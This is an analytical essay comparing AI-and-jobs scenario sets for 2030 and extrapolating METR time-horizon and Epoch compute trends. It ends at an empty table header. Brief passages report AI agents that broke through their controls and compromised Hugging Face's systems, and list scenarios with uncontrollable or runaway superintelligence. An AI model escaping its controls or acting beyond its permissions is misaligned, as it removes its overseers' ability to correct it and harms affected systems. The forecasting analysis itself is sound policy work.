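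The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) draws on workshops with companies' chief strategy officers. Its four scenarios combine different rates of AI advancement with different levels of workforce readiness, meaning how widely workers have the skills that an AI-driven economy needs.

- **Supercharged Progress** combines exponential advances with ready workers. Global growth approaches double digits, and people supervise large numbers of AI agents.
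- **The Age of Displacement** has the same pace of progress but unprepared workers. Machines take over more than half of all work tasks, and unemployment jumps.
- **Co-Pilot Economy** combines gradual progress with ready workers, who use AI mainly to do their existing jobs better.
- **Stalled Progress** has gradual progress and unprepared workers. A few companies benefit, and the rest see little from AI.

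Readiness is a natural choice for this audience because companies can influence it through training. But it helps workers less than the scenario names suggest, since wages fall steeply in most sectors even in Supercharged Progress. Part of the difference between Supercharged Progress and The Age of Displacement may also come from who owns AI, which is not one of the Forum's axes. Competition from open-source models keeps AI cheap in the former, while a handful of companies as powerful as states control it in the latter.

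O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future* suggests that another useful pair of factors might be how quickly AI becomes able to replace human work and how quickly employers adopt it. Scenarios built on this pair would focus on the gap between what AI can do and what firms do with it. The article also recommends repeating the exercise with other pairs, which is a simple way to reduce the influence of the first choice.

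*Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026) is also for business leaders. Snyder, a senior fellow at the Wharton School, published it on 24 November and begins with six months of conflicting news, including AI agents that broke through their controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Five months earlier, the British office had included runaway systems in two of its scenarios, Open Frontier and Take-Off. Part of that danger has already appeared, though neither scenario has come about.

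### National security and national productivity

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, produced two sets of scenarios for different parts of government. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote *AI National Security Scenarios* for national security officials. They asked how fast capability would grow, whether people could reliably control AI, and how many developers would be at the frontier. CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, tested the scenarios with about 30 participants in March 2025.

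Five levels of capability, two of control and three of competition gave 30 combinations, of which the authors selected five:

- **AI Stall:** AI hardly improves after 2026 but becomes more reliable and spreads widely.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI improves quickly but stops short of human-level ability, and a breakthrough could come at any time.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more rivals each control a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities.
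- **Hyperpower:** only one actor controls a superintelligence.
- **Rogue Superintelligence:** nobody can control it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They included controllable superintelligence, even though they think people are highly unlikely to be able to control it, because some companies are aiming for it. They skipped the level at which AI only matches people because they expected many fast copies of such a system to soon produce superintelligence. That assumption is highly debatable. Skipping this level leaves out the stage in which compute shortages or slow experiments might hold AI back, so the scenarios can't help a government prepare for several years of human-level AI.

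Samson, Kalash and Zivkovic (2025) wrote *AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios* for the May 2025 meeting of G7 finance ministers and central bank governors. They traced AI's effect on productivity through technological capabilities, applications and markets, and policy and regulation. They drew four scenarios, which could overlap, from country-by-country assessments of the G7, China and India, rather than listing every combination of outcomes.

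In Flat AI, protectionism and weak technical progress limit the gains to a few large companies. US-led AI brings significant gains to the United States and its trading allies. In Multipolar AI, several regions develop their own industries and smaller companies can compete. AGI brings the largest gains but also rapid job losses and wide inequality.

| Exercise | Date | Main factors | Futures | Probabilities? |
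|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | April 2025 | Speed of progress; concentration of development | 5, with two endings each | No |
| Samson and colleagues | May 2025 | Technological capabilities; applications and markets; policy and regulation | 4 | No |
| World Economic Forum | January 2026 | AI advancement; workforce readiness | 4 | No |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | 2026, from a March 2025 workshop | Capability gain; controllability; number of frontier developers | 5 | No, though the authors call some futures unlikely |
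| Government Office for Science | June 2026 | Capability; distribution; security; adoption; labour displacement; cooperation | 5 | No |

### How the sponsor's purpose shapes the factors

The two Canadian sets show the sponsor's influence most clearly, since the same institute worked on both within two months. Three of the five scenarios for security officials feature superintelligence, while Samson and colleagues left it out of their set for finance ministers. Controllability is a main factor in the security set, but trade policy matters far more in the finance set. Neither choice is wrong, but a prime minister's idea of what needs attention would differ greatly depending on which set they read.

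The choice of factors can also make a recommendation look like a finding. In the Flat AI scenario, distrust among G7 members partly explains why productivity disappoints, and the paper concludes that the scenarios provide a rationale for more G7 coordination. The World Economic Forum makes workforce readiness half of its framework and recommends investing in talent whichever future occurs. Both recommendations may well be good advice, but the writers assumed in advance that cooperation or training would matter, so the scenarios are not independent evidence that it does.

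Britain's health department adapted the UK set in a similar way. According to the Government Office for Science, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It also reinterpreted adoption, for example, to include whether the health service would become locked into one supplier's platform. These changes made the scenarios more useful for questions about health but removed the two futures in which AI disappoints. A hospital plan that relies on AI to make up for missing staff should be tested against at least one of those two.

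The OECD's four trajectories, by contrast, vary only how fast AI capability advances.

### Outcomes that recur

AI disrupts work in all of these sets of scenarios, even when technical progress is slow. CFG considers futures without disruption unlikely, because wider use of existing systems alone would change many jobs. Junior office workers have trouble finding jobs in four of the five UK scenarios and also in Stalled Progress.

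The scenario sets differ on how much AI would help the economy if progress were slow. AI adds very little to growth in Slow Burn and brings patchy gains in Stalled Progress. In AI Stall, where capability has barely moved since 2026, productivity jumps. Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that competition makes AI much more reliable and that businesses and governments then trust it. In the UK's slow-progress scenario, errors, liability and public hostility continue to hold employers back. Adoption therefore depends partly on whether reliability can improve while general capability stands still, which a single capability score would not show.

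The AI market also falls in both slow UK scenarios, both of the World Economic Forum's gradual scenarios and the calmer ending of Plateau. None of the UK or Forum scenarios combines rapid progress with a crash, although investors can lose money on a technology that works. Railways and the internet both had market crashes and went on to change the economy.

In these scenarios, a few actors also tend to control powerful AI. Distribution scores only 1 in Transformation Economy and 2 in Take-Off, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota selected no superintelligence scenario with many developers at the frontier. Agreement between these sets of scenarios is weak evidence because their authors read much of the same research. For example, the UK office and the Canadian security authors both cite METR's time horizons, and the Canadian authors also list *AI 2027* among earlier scenario studies.

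### What the sets leave out

The most important future missing from these scenarios may be one in which very capable AI is both widely available and reasonably safe. Open Frontier is the only UK scenario to score above 3 on distribution, but it scores 1 on capability and 2 on security. The World Economic Forum's Supercharged Progress comes closest, with open-source competition helping to spread powerful agents, but governments struggle to keep up. People who favour open models would probably say that the UK scenarios assume widely available AI can't be both very capable and reasonably safe. A scenario with strong AI, many developers and good defences would let a government work out what those defences would have to include.

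Social effects also get less attention than technology and geopolitics. The Government Office for Science has no separate factor for loneliness, inequality or education, though its stories mention all three. It says public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, yet trust is only one part of the adoption score. The scenarios mostly leave out pandemics, financial crises and other outside shocks, and the office suggests testing policies against these in a separate exercise.

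The UK scenarios deliberately exclude new UK policies, so officials can add one of their own and see how it fares in each. Suppose a ministry wants to retrain displaced office workers for jobs supervising AI. The scheme fits Augmented Growth, where many such jobs appear, but few appear in Slow Burn or Open Frontier. In Transformation Economy, most new jobs need physical skills or human contact, so many trainees would have prepared for the wrong work. In Take-Off, supervisors can barely follow what the AI is doing. Courses in care work or skilled trades might do better in Transformation Economy and Take-Off.

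The rule also makes the worst futures less realistic. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and the British government introduces no new response, which a real government would find hard to survive. The outcome is conditional on that inaction, so it is not a forecast. CFG instead includes European policy in its scenarios, so readers can see what a policy might achieve, but only if they accept CFG's view that it would work.

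The Government Office for Science doesn't seem to follow its own rule completely. In Augmented Growth, the most favourable UK future, the allies that agree on international safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs. AI has also transformed public services, which would be hard without decisions by the British government. The scenario therefore seems to include some of the British action that officials are supposed to use it to test.

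## The case for extending measured trends to 2030

None of the scenario sets for 2030 attaches a probability to its pace of AI progress. Researchers who extend trends start from the pace because it is the part of a scenario with the most data behind it. The fullest attempt is *AI in 2030*, which the research group Epoch AI published in 2025. Google DeepMind commissioned it, and an AI developer has an interest in forecasts that justify more investment, though Epoch says the conclusions are its own.

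Epoch's rule is to find out how fast something has grown, ask why, and assume the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the trend to end, which seems fair when the trend has a long record. The compute that developers use to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Even at the lower rate, 14 years of growth multiplies compute by more than 100 million.

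Unlike most scenarios, extending a trend also produces forecasts that people can check. Epoch points out that extending the 2020 trend in training compute could have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 reasonably accurately.

### Fitting the line

Steady doubling follows the same formula as before,

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is today's level, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

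log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d

This is a straight line with a slope of 1/d, so estimating the doubling time means finding the slope. METR did this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by using ordinary least squares to fit a line to the logarithm of each leading model's 50% time horizon against its release date. The line through the frontier models of 2019 to 2025 had a doubling time of 207 days. To estimate the uncertainty from sampling, METR resampled families of similar tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task 10,000 times. In 95% of cases the doubling time was between 166 and 240 days.

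| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Best result reported in November 2026 | – | About 40 hours |

These figures come from several versions of METR's tests, so they are not perfectly comparable. From the first figure to the last, the horizon grew about 72,000-fold, or 16 doublings.

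METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date, so the method doesn't force the results onto an exponential trend. Fithian, who criticises other parts of METR's analysis, makes this point and does not dispute the exponential growth. METR also tried linear growth and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but the exponential fitted the data to March 2025 much better than either.

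METR decided against fitting an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That is a good reason not to fit one, but it also means that nobody could detect a coming ceiling from the data so far.

### How small errors grow by 2030

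Suppose the horizon is 40 hours at the end of November 2026. The table extends it at doubling times of seven months, close to METR's original estimate, and four months, close to more recent ones. It counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| End of | Months from now | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 13 | 145 hours (under a month) | 381 hours (over 2 months) |
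| 2028 | 25 | 476 hours (3 months) | 3,000 hours (1.5 years) |
| 2029 | 37 | 1,560 hours (9 months) | 24,000 hours (12 years) |
| 2030 | 49 | 5,120 hours (2.6 years) | 195,000 hours (97 years) |

The two columns differ by a factor of less than three after a year and by a factor of 38 at the end of 2030. The doubling time is in the exponent, so a small error in it compounds. If the true doubling time is within 10% of four months, the horizon at the end of 2030 could be from 45 to 250 years. The 95% range for METR's original estimate, 166 to 240 days, gives a horizon of 1.5 to 10 years on the same date.

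Dates are much less sensitive than levels. The time until the horizon reaches a target is

t = d × log₂(target / H₀)

Getting from 40 hours to a working year takes 5.6 doublings. AI would reach a working year in October 2028 at the faster pace and March 2030 at the slower one, a gap of only 17 months. Extrapolators therefore do better to forecast when AI will reach a given level than what level it will reach by a given date. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends fits from 2019 and from 2023 until they reach a workday, a week, a month and a year. It says the dates apply only if the trend continues.

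The same formula shows that even a large uniform error in the horizons would move the dates by only months. If every horizon is too high by a factor of k, the line keeps its slope and every date moves later by d × log₂(k). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human completion times behind METR's estimates to allow for failed attempts and for tasks with few timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would move a date by about five months at the faster pace and eight at the slower. Whether METR's harder tasks went to stronger professionals remains untested, and if they did, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

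Requiring more reliability also delays the projected dates. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) concludes that AI's success rate on a given task will rise from 50% to 80% in about 14 months, or two doublings. That delay may have grown, since Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons differed by a factor of almost 11, or 3.4 doublings.

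### The trends in compute, money and electricity

Epoch applies the same method to everything that goes into building AI. These are its main trends as of 2025, with the doubling times they imply.

| Quantity | Change per year | Doubling time | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | × 4–5 | 5–6 months | 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Cost of training a frontier model | × 2.5 | 9 months | Billions of dollars per model |
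| Hardware cost of the largest computing clusters | × 1.9 | 13 months | About $200 billion |
| Total capacity of leading AI chips | × 2.3 | 10 months | Equivalent to 600 million Nvidia H100 chips |
| Power demand of frontier AI | × 2.1 | 11 months | Gigawatts for the largest models |
| Cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability | ÷ 10 or more | Halves in under 4 months | – |

A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models of 2025. The biggest AI cluster of 2020 would have taken more than 3,000 years to finish it.

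Epoch is less sure about money than about any other input. It argues that developers' revenue was growing two- to threefold a year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, enough to justify the investment. In November 2026, Epoch reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals cover more than training, so they can't be used to extend the cost line in the table, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

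The falling cost of a fixed level of ability may matter most for adoption. If that cost fell tenfold a year, a job that cost $100 to run at the end of 2025 would cost a tenth of a cent at the end of 2030. Harder jobs need more computing, but Epoch calculates that the cost per job would still fall even if the computing per job grew as fast as training compute, which grows four to five times a year.

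The trends can be checked against each other, because they have to be compatible. Epoch says that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it was running, so there was room for runs to grow faster than capacity. If runs stop getting longer, as Epoch expects, five years of growth at the rates in the table would raise that share to about 40% if training compute grows fourfold a year, and to over 100% if it grows fivefold. Only the lower end of Epoch's range is therefore consistent with its trend for chips, even before considering the physical limits on compute.

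### From compute to capability

Epoch argues that once AI starts to make progress on a kind of task, more compute usually brings predictable improvement. On this basis, it expected AI to solve SWE-bench, a benchmark of small software repairs, in 2026, and RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that take people about eight hours, in 2027. It thought AI could also solve the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath as early as 2027. By 2030, it expected AI to write complex scientific software from a plain description and answer open-ended questions about biology procedures.

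Epoch presents these as a minimum. It doesn't give a date for general intelligence, because nobody knows how much compute that would take and some abilities had no trend to extend. One was proving a substantial new theorem without help, although Epoch thought this might happen before 2030. AI systems were proving major theorems by late 2026. Extrapolation can miss sudden new abilities as well as sudden limits.

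The weak point in the argument is the link between compute and ability. Training compute accounts for only about 45% of the variation in models' scores on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reported that the year's large gains on science and mathematics benchmarks had come mostly without larger training runs. It credited reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

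Newer evidence comes from the 11 weeks METR spent inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to researchers' use of AI.

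In reply to the first point, Epoch argues that reasoning training also works better with more compute, and that it only became effective once the underlying models were large enough. But Epoch concedes that breakthroughs in method are hard to predict, and that AI could improve faster than it projects if compute isn't the main constraint. The Anthropic figures suggest that this faster improvement has begun. Compute now seems to predict developers' spending better than it predicts how quickly their models will improve.

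Some critics say that scaling has hit a wall. Epoch found little public evidence that the basic scaling laws had broken down, and it denied that larger models were disappointing on benchmarks. GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, while the usual gain from ten times the compute was 14%. Epoch accepts that each further increase in scale is harder to finance, power and supply with data. High-quality public text could run out before 2027. Epoch expects developers to make up for this with images, video and AI-generated data. Generated data could plausibly work for mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answers, but this is much less certain elsewhere.

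### When benchmarks reach their ceilings

A benchmark score cannot pass 100%, so extending it exponentially makes no sense. Analysts can instead extend the odds of a correct answer, which are p/(1 − p) for a score of p. Bengio and colleagues report that the best score on the hardest GPQA questions rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85% in October 2025. The odds therefore rose from 3:1 to almost 6:1. If they keep growing at that rate, the score will be above 99% by the end of 2030.

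That forecast may well be right, but a government would learn almost nothing from it, because a model from 2030 and a far more capable one from 2032 would get practically the same score. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of their release, so most of those that will matter in 2030 probably don't exist yet. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, each replacement has its own scale, which leaves no long-term trend to extend.

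The time horizon is one way to put results from different tests on a single scale. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks statistically. The index can draw on more kinds of test than the time horizon can, but as Fithian points out, its units have no everyday meaning, so it is hard to say what a given rise would let a firm or a ministry do.

Developers can also tune their models to do well on known tests. Epoch replies that developers did this in the past too, and that solving a benchmark still coincided with real improvement. This is a reasonable defence of the trend's direction, but it doesn't help much with predicting dates, since AI can reach the top score on a benchmark well before it is good at the work the benchmark represents.

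### Tests favour work that is easy to check

Reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, works best when a computer can check the result. The same is true of METR's tasks, so they concentrate on the work that developers can most easily train models to do better. The judgement tasks in METR's November update partly correct this. Newsroom America reports that in one of them, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

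In its first study, METR examined whether messiness affects the trend. It rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on both the messy and the tidy ones. Agents might therefore be less capable at messy work than the trend suggests, but still improve at a similar rate. However, all of these tasks were scored automatically, so the test couldn't cover the messiest work.

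Progress also varies by field. METR's comparison across domains found exponential growth in most of them, but with doubling times ranging from about 2.5 to 20 months. By the end of 2030, a time horizon would grow about 800,000-fold at the fastest of these rates and between five- and sixfold at the slowest. With rates this far apart, no single trend line can represent AI capability as a whole, and a health or transport ministry should be wary of one based on software tasks.

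The best evidence on real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which estimated how often the company's agents completed its researchers' tasks without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data like these that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work and how fast it is improving. Naam finds that the time horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's trend would imply.

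Fitting METR's curve to the four percentages gives a rough idea of who is right. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months, which is within the range of METR's own estimates. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This result is fragile because it depends on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the table, but it is consistent with Naam's view. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, but only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones. Firms that want to leave AI unsupervised need it to become more reliable.

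The level is also about one-eighteenth of METR's 40 hours. This may be partly because METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to them, while OpenAI's researchers know their own systems and could finish in an afternoon what takes a newcomer a week. When METR tested agents on some of its own software repairs in 2025, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' success matched what the contractors' times would predict.

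Results at OpenAI also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. Epoch AI has since tested six models, including the two that lead its index, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. It answers the general objection by saying that imperfect tests still reflect some real progress and that any reading of the trend should account for their limits. That seems right, as long as readers don't take "a horizon of one year" to mean that a model can do a year of someone's job.

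### Where the line starts

A trend's start date can affect the forecast more than all of the statistical error. In METR's original data, the time horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019, but every 143 days for models released in 2024. Extending the trend from 2019 put a one-month horizon in about mid-2029, while extending the 2024 trend put it in 2027 or possibly late 2026. METR had little confidence in the faster trend because it was based on only seven models from 2024 and early 2025.

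The faster trend has been more accurate so far. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling time of 207 days gives about 12 hours for November 2026, and a doubling time of 143 days gives about 30 hours. The reported figure was around 40 hours. This doesn't show that the most recent slope is always the best. The horizons in the first table doubled every 3.7 months between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and then about every five months up to November, so a forecaster could choose a period that shows either acceleration or slowing.

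The same problem affects METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration is a return to normal. Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Forecasters can avoid relying on a single rate of progress by considering several ways the trend could change, as the OECD does.

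### Long tasks are hard to measure

The latest points on the line are also the least certain. Understanding AI notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to 15 months of progress at the pace of one doubling every four months. A test can only locate a model's limit if it contains plenty of tasks that the model fails, and in May METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

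Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to make. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were counted as taking people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the lengths of the rest were estimates. Kinniment and colleagues write in the title of METR's November update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

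If the trend holds, measuring time horizons will become harder because the tasks will take people longer to complete. METR's original study used 2,529 hours of human work to time 148 tasks. Four attempts at a single one-month task would take 668 hours, over a quarter of that total. Four attempts at a one-year task would take 8,000 hours, and the time horizon of the best models would double at least once before the four people finished.

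## Turning one trend into four scenarios: the OECD's trajectories

A forecaster who distrusts any single doubling time can draw several curves from the same starting point and ask what AI would be like at the end of each. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) does this for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that advises governments on economic policy. It uses evidence up to October 2025. The OECD published it in February 2026 as a working paper, so it doesn't represent the organisation's official views.

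The four scenarios differ in how fast the most advanced AI improves up to mid-2030.

- **Progress Stalls.** The best systems closely resemble those of 2025, though firms keep finding new uses for them. AI quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but it needs detailed prompts and checking. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.
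- **Progress Slows.** AI is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, and people review its important decisions. The parallel is antibiotics, where a rush of discoveries from the 1940s to the 1960s used up the easy finds.
- **Progress Continues.** AI completes many professional tasks that take people about a month, as long as the work is purely digital. People set its goals and limits. The parallel is Moore's law.
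- **Progress Accelerates.** AI equals or beats people at most or all cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals that it can revise, though robots still lag. The parallel is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell at an increasing rate.

Hobbs and colleagues judge all four scenarios plausible and give none a probability. The experts they consulted, who included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, mostly described levels of performance that matched Progress Slows or Progress Continues. Some also found Progress Accelerates plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. These views are only weak evidence about which scenarios are likelier, because there were only nine interviews and the experts had little confidence in their own predictions.

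### Nine abilities instead of one score

The OECD rates AI capability on nine indicators, whereas the British scenarios use a single score. Each indicator has five levels, with level 5 roughly equal to human performance. The indicators include metacognition, which is the ability to check one's own reasoning and know what one doesn't know, and robotic intelligence, which is the ability to act independently in natural surroundings.

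| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
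| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The slow-progress and steady-progress scenarios have the same hypothetical 2030 scores for language and social interaction, but different scores for problem solving, memory and the other abilities that determine whether AI can work alone. A ministry that judged progress by how well chatbots talk might therefore not notice which of the two scenarios was happening.

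These scores assume that each ability keeps its present pace relative to the others. Eight variants, two for each scenario, relax that assumption. In Simple AI Agents, a variant of Progress Stalls, only metacognition improves, from 2 to 3. AI can then do simple computer tasks with acceptable reliability, and harder ones in fields with plenty of training data, such as software engineering. Digital-Only AI, a variant of Progress Continues, keeps the gains in thinking but leaves physical abilities at today's level.

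Forgetful AI, the other variant of Progress Continues, is the most instructive because it shows how one bottleneck can lower three scores. Developers fail to give AI a reliable memory, so its memory score stays at 3. Problem solving then drops from 4 to 3 and social interaction from 3 to 2, because both depend on remembering what happened earlier. A single capability score would not show that memory was the cause.

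### Four curves from one starting point

Hobbs and colleagues used trend extrapolation to make the scenarios concrete, as one of many inputs alongside published research and the interviews. They took the time horizon on software tasks and its long-run doubling time of seven months, and applied a different rule in each scenario.

- In Progress Stalls, the horizon levels off at twice its observed value.
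- In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
- In Progress Continues, every doubling takes seven months.
- In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, the total time for n doublings is

T(n) = d + dr + dr² + … + dr^(n−1) = d(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

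When r is 1, this equals n × d. If d is seven months, four doublings take 43 months in Progress Slows (r = 1.3), 28 months in Progress Continues (r = 1) and 24 months in Progress Accelerates (r = 0.9).

Hobbs and colleagues start from GPT-5's 50% horizon, which they give as 217 minutes in one place and 137 in another. The 217 looks like a misreading of METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes. The published results, about 4 hours if progress stalls and 24 days if it continues steadily, also fit only the lower number. But METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose to 214 minutes when it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, so a curve that starts at 217 happens to be the fairer one to compare with measurements from 2026.

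The table applies all four rules over the 56 months from the end of October 2025, when the paper's evidence stops, to the end of June 2030. It assumes that the first doubling takes seven months and that growth is steady within each doubling. These conventions reproduce the published figure of 24 days.

| Scenario | Doublings by mid-2030 | 50% success, from 137 minutes | 50% success, from 217 minutes | 80% success, from 26 minutes |
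|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1 | 4.6 hours | 7.2 hours | 52 minutes |
| Slows | 4.6 | 57 hours | 90 hours | 11 hours |
| Continues | 8 | 585 hours | 926 hours (over the cap) | 111 hours |
| Accelerates | 15.3 | 91,000 hours (over the cap) | 145,000 hours (over the cap) | 17,000 hours (over the cap) |

Hobbs and colleagues cap the time horizon at one month because they assume it stops being a useful measure beyond that length. They report anything longer only as "more than a month."

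The OECD's month has 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, because it counts nights and weekends. METR's working month has 167 hours. The OECD's cap is therefore more than four months of one person's work, its "24 days" is three and a half months, and its "2 days" in Progress Slows is well over a working week. The curves project more capable AI than their labels suggest, and more capable AI than the scenario text, which describes Progress Continues as AI doing tasks of roughly a month.

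Hobbs and colleagues applied the same rules to six other kinds of task. The starting points came from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which warned that much of the data was less robust than the data for software. These are four of the published results, at 50% success.

| Task | Doubling time | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics problems | 2.9 months | 3 hours | 17 days | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |
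| Using real websites | 5 months | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | Over 1 month |
| Simulated robot arm | 6 months | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over 1 month |
| Driving without human help | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

The choice of scenario makes a very large difference for websites but hardly any for driving, because the scenarios adjust the pace of progress at each doubling rather than each year. Driving goes through fewer than three doublings by 2030, so its pace has little chance to change, while a field that doubles every few months slows down or speeds up many times. There is no obvious reason why a chip shortage, for example, would slow a field at each doubling rather than over time. Adjusting the pace each year would treat the fields more evenly.

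### How a shrinking doubling time reaches infinity

When r is below 1, r^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time never exceeds

d / (1 − r)

In Progress Accelerates, that limit is 7 / 0.1 = 70 months. Any number of doublings fits into those 70 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon at the end of August 2031. For hard mathematics problems, the same rule gives a limit of 29 months, which falls in the spring of 2028. The one-month cap keeps these infinities out of the published tables.

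In Progress Slows, by contrast, neither the total time nor the horizon has a limit. The horizon grows roughly in proportion to time raised to the power 2.6, which is far slower than exponential growth.

An infinite horizon would mean that AI succeeds at least half the time on a task of any length, as a competent organisation might. Hobbs and colleagues describe AI in Progress Accelerates as able to act over any time horizon, so the scenario matches the curve. The difficulty is the date, which depends almost entirely on r.

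The paper dates this scenario to 2027 if each doubling is 30% faster than the last, to 2034 if each is 3% faster, and to 2037 if the doubling time never changes. Those dates fit a threshold about 20 doublings away.

| Each doubling is faster by | Time for 20 doublings | Date reached | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23 months | October 2027 | October 2027 |
| 10% | 61 months | December 2030 | August 2031 |
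| 3% | 106 months | September 2034 | April 2045 |
| 0% | 140 months | June 2037 | Never |

Twenty doublings from 26 minutes is about 450,000 hours, or more than 200 years of one person's work. This threshold is odd because the paper treats the measure as unreliable beyond one month. With steady doubling, AI's time horizon at 80% success would pass one month in early 2032, so the 2037 date can only come from extending the trend far beyond that limit.

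Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary", because nobody knows how much faster new methods, larger training runs or AI's help with coding would make progress. The data can't provide a better number, since no measurement available in 2025 could distinguish a 3% acceleration from none. At 3%, the second doubling takes only six days less than the first, while the 95% range for METR's original doubling time spanned more than two months. Unlike a curve with no acceleration, however, a curve with 3% acceleration eventually reaches infinity.

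### What later measurements show

The three growth curves are identical for the first seven months, rising from 217 minutes to about 5.4 hours at the end of February 2026. The Government Office for Science cites a measured horizon of 12 hours for that month, which is above both that projection and the stall plateau of 7.2 hours.

METR's David Rein called that measurement "extremely noisy" (quoted in Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), and its confidence interval is wide enough to include the plateau. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact, but the November 2026 figure of about 40 hours makes that much harder to believe.

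| 50% time horizon | End of November 2026 | Date the curve reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
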